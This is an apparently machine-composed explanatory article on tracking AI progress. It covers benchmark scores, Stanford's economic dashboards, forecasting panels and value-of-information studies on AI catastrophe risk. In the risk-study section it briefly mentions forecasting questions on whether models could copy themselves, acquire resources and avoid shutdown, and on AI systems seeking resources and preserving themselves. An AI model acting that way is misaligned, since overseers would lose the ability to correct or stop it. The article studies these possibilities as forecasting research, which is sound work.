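# Is AI becoming more capable and dangerous faster than expected? The case for publishing indicators that show no change

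## What AI indicator records are and what they are meant to settle

Artificial intelligence (AI) improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters had expected, but broad economic statistics, such as total employment and output growth, barely moved. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an example of each. Todd, who writes about AI, had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the score had reached 94% by September. Like most forecasters, Todd had also expected most of the economy to carry on much as before, and so far it has.

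Researchers, companies and private individuals track developments like these in public lists of measurements. An *indicator record* is a dated list of this kind that includes the measurements that did not change. Leaving those out can mislead readers. Someone who saw the mathematics score but no employment figure might well assume that the labour market had changed as much as the test results.

### Three separate questions

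The question of whether AI is becoming more capable and dangerous faster than expected combines three questions, and evidence that helps answer one may be useless for another.

One question is whether AI is more capable than people expected. Answering it requires a test score and a forecast recorded beforehand, so the answer depends on whose forecast is used. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another survey, whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right. The main exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on which AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

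To judge whether AI is changing the economy and society, researchers can compare the present with earlier years, or compare workers and firms that AI has affected more with those it has affected less. Neither comparison requires a forecast. An answer of "not yet" does not show that AI has fallen short of expectations, because a forecaster who predicted no large change by 2026 would have been right.

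Judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous requires evidence of what a system could do if someone misused it or lost control of it, and of the harm AI has already caused. Capability scores provide only part of this evidence. A model that gets better at translation is probably no more dangerous, while one that gets better at breaking into computers probably is, though defenders can use the same skill.

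### Terms

An *indicator* is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because changes in it would help answer a stated question. For example, the share of hacking exercises that AI systems can solve is an indicator for the question of whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

A reading means little without a *baseline*, the level or trend it is compared with. Many economists expect AI to raise US productivity eventually. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate, that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in that quarter. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, the rise was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Someone who compares consecutive quarters may therefore see much faster growth than someone who compares years. Even the claim that the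 economy is "almost still" holds only relative to a baseline.

The *threshold* is how far a reading must be from the baseline to count as change, and whoever keeps the record has to set it before knowing the reading. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) looks for signs of explosive AI-driven growth in twelve US economic series. It counts a reading as evidence only if the reading reaches the 80th percentile of a range the lab simulates from older data.

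A *flat reading* is one that differs from its baseline by no more than the threshold. For instance, output growth on the lab's list was flat in July 2026. A reading can be flat even when the quantity it measures is changing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. On software tasks, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If that trend is the baseline, a new reading exactly on it is flat, even though the time horizon has more than tripled in twelve months.

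People expect a *leading indicator* to move before the effect of interest and a *lagging indicator* to move only after the effect has begun. For job loss from AI, the national unemployment rate is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after people lose work. A candidate for a leading indicator is the employment of people in their early twenties in occupations with high *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment in this group is about 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. They found no widespread job loss across the economy. Calling this series a leading indicator is a prediction that wider job loss will follow, and the three economists do not know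 whether the gap will keep widening, settle or reverse.

### From capability to harm

Indicators also measure different stages in a sequence. An AI system gains a capability, people and firms adopt it, their use grows enough to measurably affect something like productivity or hiring, and some of the effects are harmful. Much of the confusion about the pace of AI comes from treating a measurement of one stage as a measurement of the next.

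The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes data on several of the links. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) summarises its figures on capability and adoption, and *The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026) includes a count of reported incidents.

| Link | Example of an indicator | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of cybersecurity problems that AI agents solve | 93%, against 15% in 2024 | Lynch |
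| Adoption | Share of the population using generative AI | 53% within three years | Lynch |
| Measured effect | Growth of US total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | No break from recent levels, July 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Harm | Reported AI incidents | 362 in 2025, a record | Stanford HAI |

One link can change while the next does not, for several reasons. Fitting a new tool into an organisation takes time, and Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes the spread of AI through workplaces and communities as slow and uneven. Test scores can also rise faster than usefulness. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts about AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, Steve Newman observed that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the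 scenario's apparent accuracy. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work on AI itself, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The forecasters replied that they had graded themselves harshly on uplift, and that the revenue of the leading AI companies, which they regard as a fairly direct sign of real-world capability, had since passed their prediction.

Adoption can in turn change some people's working lives without showing up in a national total. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7% of employment in the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of these workers in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Even if every worker of that age held an exposed job, an 11% fall would reduce total employment by less than 1% over three and a half years,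 which ordinary hiring elsewhere could easily hide.

Standard statistics also miss some benefits. Lynch reports that the AI Index values generative AI tools at $172 billion a year to US consumers, who often pay nothing for them. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people buy, so it leaves out much of that value.

The links also don't always change in order. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI, because they expect to deploy it. In other cases the effects may appear only after formal adoption, so Revelio, which sells workforce data, tracks exposure and adoption separately. Harm can also occur without some of the links. One attacker with a capable model could do serious damage before most firms had adopted it, and productivity statistics would give no warning. Flat productivity figures are therefore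 weak evidence that AI is safe, and a productivity boom would not by itself be a sign of danger.

### Who keeps such records, and for whom

The most systematic records of AI's economic effects come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which launched three dashboards in June 2026. They cover employment (using data from the payroll company ADP), economy-wide signs of transformation, and adoption. The *AI Economic Indicators* project page lists policymakers, business executives and individual workers as its readers. Its questions include how AI affects jobs and wages, whether those effects reach productivity and GDP, and whether the usual economic measures capture the benefits at all.

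The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, argues that society should not depend on anecdotes or lagging indicators. Yet the lab deliberately favors direct measures of economic impact in its transformation dashboard over leading indicators, which it considers more speculative. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because payroll data on young workers may give a false early signal, while economy-wide series may confirm a real change too late for anyone to prepare. A record that includes both lets readers see when they differ, as they do now.

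Annual reports cover more topics and come out less often. The AI Index has followed the field since 2017, from research output and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion. Stanford HAI lists policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public among the index's readers. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) says that much of the work on his annual report goes into deciding what deserves the reader's attention. This selection makes the report a useful digest of the year, whereas an indicator record tracks the same quantities each time, whether or not they have become interesting.

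The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford study described in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is slower still. The study's third report came out in November 2026, and two accounts of it show how easily different questions about AI's progress are confused. Constantin's headline in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) was that AI "is not yet paying its way". Lynch, writing for Stanford, summarized the same report as finding a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". Both can be true, because Constantin's headline concerns economic returns, while Lynch's summary compares the technology with what people foresaw and with the rules they have made for it.

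Forecasting groups record beliefs about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on LEAP, a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, which is a real change in an indicator that measures opinion.

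Survey projects ask the public instead. The Global Pulse, a set of indicators updated every two months, covers people's use of AI, their trust in it and their views of its overall impact across many countries. Respondents say how often they notice AI systems and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. As Jackson points out, AI may work unseen inside institutions or behind cheap software, so a large change could happen without a visible start. The project therefore uses questions about perception to complement visible statistics such as unemployment rates. Perceptions can also mislead, since a person may blame AI for a job loss that had another cause.

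Individual commentators fill some of the gaps. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures related to "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and the state. Others, including Todd and Cotra, publicly review their own forecasts and say where they went wrong.

Few of the people who keep these records expect a single reading to settle the question. Revelio Labs does not claim to know definitively whether AI will raise or lower employment, and it promises to update the same metrics each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues aim to make AI's effects on work measurable and do not treat their own study as definitive.

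### Measurements and scorecards

A record of measurements gives the level of some quantity on some date. Todd's review is a related kind of document, a scorecard, which lists predictions and marks each one right or wrong once the outcome is known. A scorecard's overall result therefore depends heavily on which predictions it includes.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on the small website AI Forecast Ledger, collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five of its eleven predictions had come due, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included a forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of that page would conclude that AI keeps falling short of predictions, while a reader of Todd would conclude that almost everyone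 expected too little. These conclusions are consistent because the same progress can fall short of famous predictions, which tend to be bold, and exceed the median forecast of a large panel, which tends to be cautious.

Someone also has to judge whether the predictions on a scorecard came true. The *State of AI Report*, which grades its own predictions each year, had forecast that local opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026. Opposition became a campaign issue and critics of data centres won primaries, but the report came out before the November results and graded the prediction "partial". Another grader might have left it open. A measurement also requires judgement, mainly about what to measure and how, but the people who maintain it can publish the number without deciding who was right.

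The two kinds of document still depend on each other, most obviously when a forecaster predicted that little would happen. Todd could count the forecast of a largely undisturbed economy as correct only because statisticians kept publishing employment and GDP figures even when they showed nothing remarkable.

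## Choosing indicators and deciding in advance what counts as change

An indicator record could track any of hundreds of quantities, but most would be of little use. However easy a quantity is to measure, and however much it moves, it helps answer the record's question only if people who disagree about that question expect different readings. If people who expect fast progress in AI and people who expect slow progress both predict that spending on data centres will double, a doubling does not help settle their disagreement. The likelihood ratio, which is how probable a reading is under one view divided by how probable it is under another, would be close to 1.

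### Indicators that separate rival views

Steve Newman built a list of indicators on this principle in early 2025. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Newman defines as AI able to take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost. Newman wrote out the slowest and fastest scenarios that seemed defensible, then looked for where they differed.

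In the slow scenario, larger models and more training data bring smaller gains than before. Models that reason step by step keep setting records on tests, but they improve mainly at self-contained problems with clear right answers. Such problems make up only part of most jobs, so the overall benefit is limited. If AI did half of someone's work instantly, the other half would still take as long as it does now. AI agents, which pursue a goal over a long period with little supervision, mostly disappoint. AI doubles the speed of AI research but does not supply the new ideas the research needs. By 2035, AI has disrupted some companies and job markets, but life as a whole is not drastically different.

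In the fast scenario, machine-generated data makes up for the growing shortage of good human-written text. AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up, and agents become widely useful in 2026. Even in this scenario, Newman had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years.

The indicators come from the differences. Newman proposed watching whether:

- better reasoning extends to tasks without clear right answers, and users find it reliable;
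- AI can handle work that requires it to find information for itself, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's own files;
- agents resist tricks and scams well enough for people to adopt them widely;
- people use AI for longer and longer tasks;
- adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts who rearrange their work to suit the tool;
- larger models still bring broad improvements, and spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically;
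- at least one breakthrough a year matches the invention of reasoning models.

On a fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

FrontierMath scores keep improving in both the fast and slow scenarios, so the jump to 94% that surprised Todd is weaker evidence for the fast one than it might seem. Newman counted superhuman scores as a sign of fast progress only when they came with reliable performance in practice and benefits outside mathematics, science and programming.

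Slow adoption is also hard to interpret. Newman pointed out that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests could hold back adoption without holding back AI development, so the wider economy might lag until AI was close to radically superhuman. A flat productivity figure in 2026 therefore fits both scenarios fairly well. But if the main obstacle is inertia, AI may not yet be flexible enough to fit into a workplace as a new employee would, which points to the slow scenario.

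The list is more useful as a way of thinking than as a record. Newman suspected that outsiders would not be able to see the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the other items have no threshold, so two people who watched the same events in 2026 could easily disagree about whether, for example, there had been "major progress" on agents.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from three main disputes among experts: whether present methods can produce AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data, how quickly very capable AI would change the economy, and how quickly AI would improve further once it could do much of the research itself. The report then lists indicators to monitor and the dispute each one bears on. (Language models did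 most of the drafting, under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised the text.)

| Area | What to monitor | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests designed to resist memorisation | Whether present methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does; its contribution to new research directions | How fast AI will improve once it helps to build AI |
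| Economic usefulness | Productivity effects across skill levels; depth of adoption; national productivity | How quickly capability changes the economy |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training the largest models; whether capability keeps rising with it | Whether present methods are reaching diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of security-related evaluations, such as hacking and biology | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

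On the first dispute, Sarma and colleagues make the same point as Newman. Both sides expect test scores to keep rising, so the informative question is whether the improvement carries over to tasks unlike those in training. An indicator can also quickly stop being useful. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues placed leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September the test could measure almost no further progress.

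The researchers themselves say that the economic indicators are the weakest at separating the rival views. One would see rapid uptake with little effect on national statistics if AI were going to spread slowly, but also in the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising and investing before the gains appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the dispute may stay open until people can observe how well much more capable systems fare against the same obstacles.

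*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's publication of the same title, economists expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than today's, yet expected US output, productivity and labour force participation to stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. Ordinary growth over the next few years would therefore surprise few of them, and it could not test their beliefs about highly capable AI until firms were using such AI.

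Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts find it hard to specify thresholds in advance and argue about their significance once AI has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues still recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, or largely automating more than half of AI research. These recommendations are compatible because people can agree in advance that a certain reading will count as change, and decide how to respond once they know the circumstances.

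### Which answers would change people's minds about risk

Newman and the RAND researchers chose their indicators by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to calculate how informative different indicators would be in the dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The sceptics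 spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

The participants proposed events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to work out how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen. They then calculated the *value of information*, which is how far a person should expect their belief to shift when they learn whether the event happened.

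Their published examples match a standard formula from information theory. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the question:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here D measures how far a new belief p is from the old belief q. In one example from the study, a person puts U at 20% and C at 35%, and would raise U to 28% if C happened and lower it to 15.7% if C did not. With logarithms to base 10, the two values of D are about 0.0080 and 0.0027. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen has a value of about 0.217 for the same person, so learning the answer to C provides roughly 2% of the maximum.

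One of the best questions for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, removing roughly 5% of the disagreement.

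Economic growth was much less informative. The question of whether US growth would average at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030 had a median value of information of zero in both groups. Many participants saw no clear connection with the danger, since fast growth could mean that AI had become powerful or that people had learned to control it. Others thought 4% growth would reveal little, because the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. A much higher threshold made growth more informative to the concerned group. Their most valuable question was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, at 8.9% of the maximum, though it had almost no value for the sceptics.

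The wording of a question also mattered. Both groups cared about whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek resources and preserve themselves. Yet by the median measure, they learned nothing from a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of such behaviour. One participant thought examples would be easy to produce, and another could not tell who would decide what counted. The METR question covered much the same worry but was about specific abilities.

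For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would, and the concerned group wanted to know the same about researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An opinion survey can therefore be a useful indicator even for someone who cares only about the danger, because when well-informed people change their minds, it suggests they have seen something new.

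An indicator can still be worth including when its value of information is low. The median sceptic would have raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The sceptics thought this so unlikely that the question's value of information was close to zero. A count of such events would probably stay flat year after year, but it takes little effort to keep, and any change would matter a great deal.

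In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 specialists and three superforecasters. They wrote 75 questions from the interviews and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones, and among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

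The best new question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, supplied 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Revenue from deep learning came third among the new questions at 1.7%, so at least some economic measures can be useful for this purpose. The comparison is slightly unfair because the websites' questions are not selected for how informative they are about extinction.

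Both studies had few participants, and many of the forecasts were quick guesses about remote possibilities. Rosenberg and colleagues also examined questions one at a time, so they could not tell how much several surprising answers together would change people's minds. Still, the results give a rough idea of how much such evidence shifts people's views. A record of growth, employment and test scores can show how those measures are changing, but a few years of readings are unlikely to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

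### The Transformation Tracker

The question about 4% growth shows that the choice of an indicator depends closely on the choice of threshold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has published its reasoning on both for the Transformation Tracker (originally the "Takeoff Tracker"), its dashboard of twelve US economic series.

The tracker's question comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who asked in 2021 whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. The lab kept three of the six tests.

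| Nordhaus's test | Kept? | The lab's reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes | |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes | |
| Capital can readily substitute for labour | No | Timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
| The ratio of capital to output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate | No | The ratio could move in either direction |
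| A rising amount of productivity growth escapes the official accounts | No | Regular estimates are hard to find |

The ratio of capital to output fails as an indicator because the same hypothesis predicts both a rise and a fall, so someone could present either as a sign of transformation. Firms may accumulate machines before automation greatly increases output, which would raise the ratio. Once growth depends mainly on accumulating capital, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, which would lower the ratio. The lab objects to the other two tests on practical grounds, and it plans to add a measure of uncounted productivity from another of its projects.

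The lab then added its own series. Output growth and labour productivity growth follow directly from the idea of an economy that no longer needs much human work. Energy use should rise because computers and factories need power. Two further series measure the share of spending on a product that eventually pays for capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. At 100%, machines would make the product, and the machines that make it, without any paid labour.

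Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a partial exception to the lab's preference for direct measures of impact. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. Expectations of explosive growth could therefore raise real rates before any such growth occurs. Real rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavier government borrowing.

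### From a reading to a rating

The lab first arranges every series so that an increase points towards transformation. It converts each share s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), because the statistical model assumes a quantity without limits and a share must stay between 0 and 1. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2.

Next it fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Economic series tend to stay above or below such a line for a while, since a year of high interest rates often follows another. The lab allows for this with an *autoregressive* model, in which each departure from the line, e(t), depends on the previous p departures and a new random shock, u(t):

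e(t) = φ₁e(t − 1) + … + φₚe(t − p) + u(t)

The lab chooses p for each series from the same data. A model that left out the persistence in a series would make a long but ordinary run of high readings look more unusual than it was.

The lab then simulates what each series might have done after 2019 without a transformation. It generates an artificial history from the fitted model, refits the model to that history, and uses the new fit to simulate later values. Two decades of data are not enough to determine the true line exactly, so each artificial history gives a slightly different one. Repeating the process produces a range that reflects both random shocks and uncertainty about the line. The simulated values are centred on the line's 2010 level, as if the trend had stopped that year.

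Finally, the lab compares a one-year moving average of the real data with one-year moving averages from the simulations. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory evidence". One between the 20th and 80th percentiles is "neutral", one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild evidence", and one at the 95th or above is "strong evidence". A neutral rating corresponds to a flat reading. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

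| Indicator | Rating | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below an earlier peak |
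| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Fluctuating around its historical average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside the historical range |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic, and rising |
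| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continuing its long rise |
| Software and research as a share of private business assets | Strong | Continuing its long rise |

No indicator was contradictory. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and its AI Economic Indicators page still carried that verdict in late July. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) similarly judged that AI had had a small effect on national productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors older than the spread of generative AI. They had completed most of their analysis in June, so the paper provides a second opinion on roughly the same period but little evidence about the months after it.

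Fixing thresholds in advance is meant to stop anyone from picking a threshold after seeing whether the data would cross it. The tracker's first ratings are only partly protected from this, because several years of post-2019 data were already public when the lab launched the tracker. Later readings will be a better test if the lab doesn't change the rule.

### Why an old trend can count as strong evidence

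Both strong ratings went to series that were continuing patterns already years old. This results from holding the simulated range at its 2010 level.

Suppose capital's share of income was 35% in 2010 and rose by 0.2 percentage points a year both before and after, reaching 38.2% by 2026. Suppose also that the 95th percentile is 37% in the lab's simulations, which assume no rise after 2010. The 38.2% reading would then count as strong evidence of transformation. If the lab had instead extended the pre-2010 trend to 2026, the simulated range would have been centred on 38.2%, and the same reading would have been neutral.

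The lab gives two reasons for its choice. First, some series were falling before 2019. If the baseline kept falling too, such a series could count as evidence of transformation just by levelling off, whereas a baseline fixed in 2010 requires it to climb back to a higher level. Second, the lab wants to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. An economy on its way to full automation would probably have a rising capital share for a long time, so a continued rise fits that possibility better than one that stops.

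Whether this is sensible depends on what the reader wants to know. The level of capital's share matters to someone asking whether capital is coming to earn almost everything in the economy, however long ago the rise began. The extended trend is a better baseline for judging whether generative AI has changed the economy since late 2022, so that AI isn't credited with a rise that was already under way. Using that baseline would probably turn both strong ratings neutral, since the lab describes each series as continuing its historical trend, and the tracker would then contain no strong evidence.

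Changing the baseline could also add evidence, because any neutral series that had been declining until 2019 and then levelled off might move up to mild or strong. The rating for information-processing equipment also depends on the starting point. Its share of business equipment is high compared with the 2010 trend level but about the same as in the early 2000s, and the transformation the tracker is meant to detect did not follow then.

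A record can reduce the confusion by giving both comparisons. Describing capital's share as "well above its 2010 level and close to its earlier trend" takes more words than calling it "strong", but it lets readers use the comparison that suits their question.

### Chance results among many indicators

Even if AI has not changed the economy, some readings will cross a threshold by chance. A series that behaves exactly as the lab's simulations assume has a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile and a 5% chance of reaching the 95th. Among twelve such series, an average of 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 will reach the 80th percentile. If the series are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the 95th and is rated "strong" is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

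In July 2026, six of the twelve indicators were at or above the 80th percentile, compared with the 2.4 expected by chance on average. If the twelve were independent, six or more would reach that level by chance only about 2% of the time, so the July readings look like good evidence that something has changed.

However, the indicators are not independent. Both productivity series are calculated using output growth, electricity accounts for part of primary energy use, and two of the capital measures include software. A boom, a recession or a revision to the official accounts could therefore move several ratings together. This correlation does not change the average of 2.4, but it means that long stretches with few high readings alternate with periods that have many.

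The effect can be large. The table compares twelve independent indicators with lists in which some of the indicators always move in perfect step.

| How the twelve indicators move | Average number at or above the 80th percentile | Chance of six or more there | Chance of at least one at or above the 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.4 | 2% | 46% |
| In six identical pairs | 2.4 | 10% | 26% |
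| In four identical groups of three | 2.4 | 18% | 19% |
| All identically | 2.4 | 20% | 5% |

Positive correlation makes a single strong rating less likely to occur by chance and makes many mild ones at once more likely. The real series are only partly correlated, so the chance of six high readings is probably between 2% and 20%. The lab could narrow this range by simulating all twelve series together, with their historical correlations, as well as one at a time.

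The calculation also assumes that each series would have stayed around its 2010 level without a transformation. This is doubtful for the two series with strong ratings, which were rising before generative AI existed. Without them, four of the remaining ten are at or above the 80th percentile, and independent series would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. But a record-keeper ought to decide which indicators to drop before seeing their ratings, so this figure is only a rough check.

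The more often an indicator is updated, the more likely it is to suggest a change at some point when nothing has changed. Each monthly reading is an average over a year, so the readings overlap heavily and twelve updates carry much less of this risk than twelve independent tests would. The risk builds up over longer periods. If one indicator's readings in five successive years were independent, it would have a 23% chance of reaching the 95th percentile at least once without any real change.

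A common remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the indicators. To keep the chance of any false "strong" rating at or below 5%, however the indicators are correlated, the threshold for each of the twelve would have to be about the 99.6th percentile. But the record would then miss more real changes, especially small or recent ones.

Another remedy is to set a threshold for the whole list, for example by announcing that the overall verdict will change only when eight of the twelve indicators reach the 80th percentile. If the indicators moved in six identical pairs, eight would reach that level by chance less than 2% of the time, compared with 10% for six indicators. The Stanford lab's published method rates each indicator separately and has no such rule. The lab judged from the twelve ratings together that there is no decisive evidence, but another economist could reach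 a different conclusion from the same six neutral, four mild and two strong ratings.

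## Recording what people expected and scoring AI progress against it

The Stanford lab compares new readings with older data. This comparison can show that a series has changed, but not whether anyone expected the change. Judging that requires dated forecasts. People have recorded these in four main forms, each scored differently.

| Form | What it provides | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Forecasts from the same people, month after month | Compare the median with the outcome, and follow how individuals change their minds |
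| One-off survey | Many people's forecasts on one date | Compare the median with the outcome |
| Detailed scenario | A dated path for many quantities at once | Work out how fast reality is moving along the path |
| Public statement | Usually a bold claim with a rough deadline | Decide whether it came true in time |

Scoring probabilities requires a further rule, because a forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong by itself. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 30% forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

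### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has over 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Members of the public also answer its questions.

When two ordinary surveys taken years apart give different medians, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have replied. Sarma and colleagues note that surveying a fixed panel, made up of the same people each time, lets researchers follow individuals and may help them tell real changes of mind from noise.

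In spring 2026, LEAP repeated its summer 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale of technologies where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents (74%) stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

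The medians also hide a wide spread of views. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, in LEAP's early results, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A record of forecasts can misstate what people believe. In an early question, LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a member who was certain that progress would not be rapid might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

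### What the panel predicted and what happened

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and made formal but rushed forecasts. The October 2026 review compares them with other members' forecasts and with what happened. The table adds LEAP's medians for the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most members | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
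| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average member | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Medians for the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3. Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
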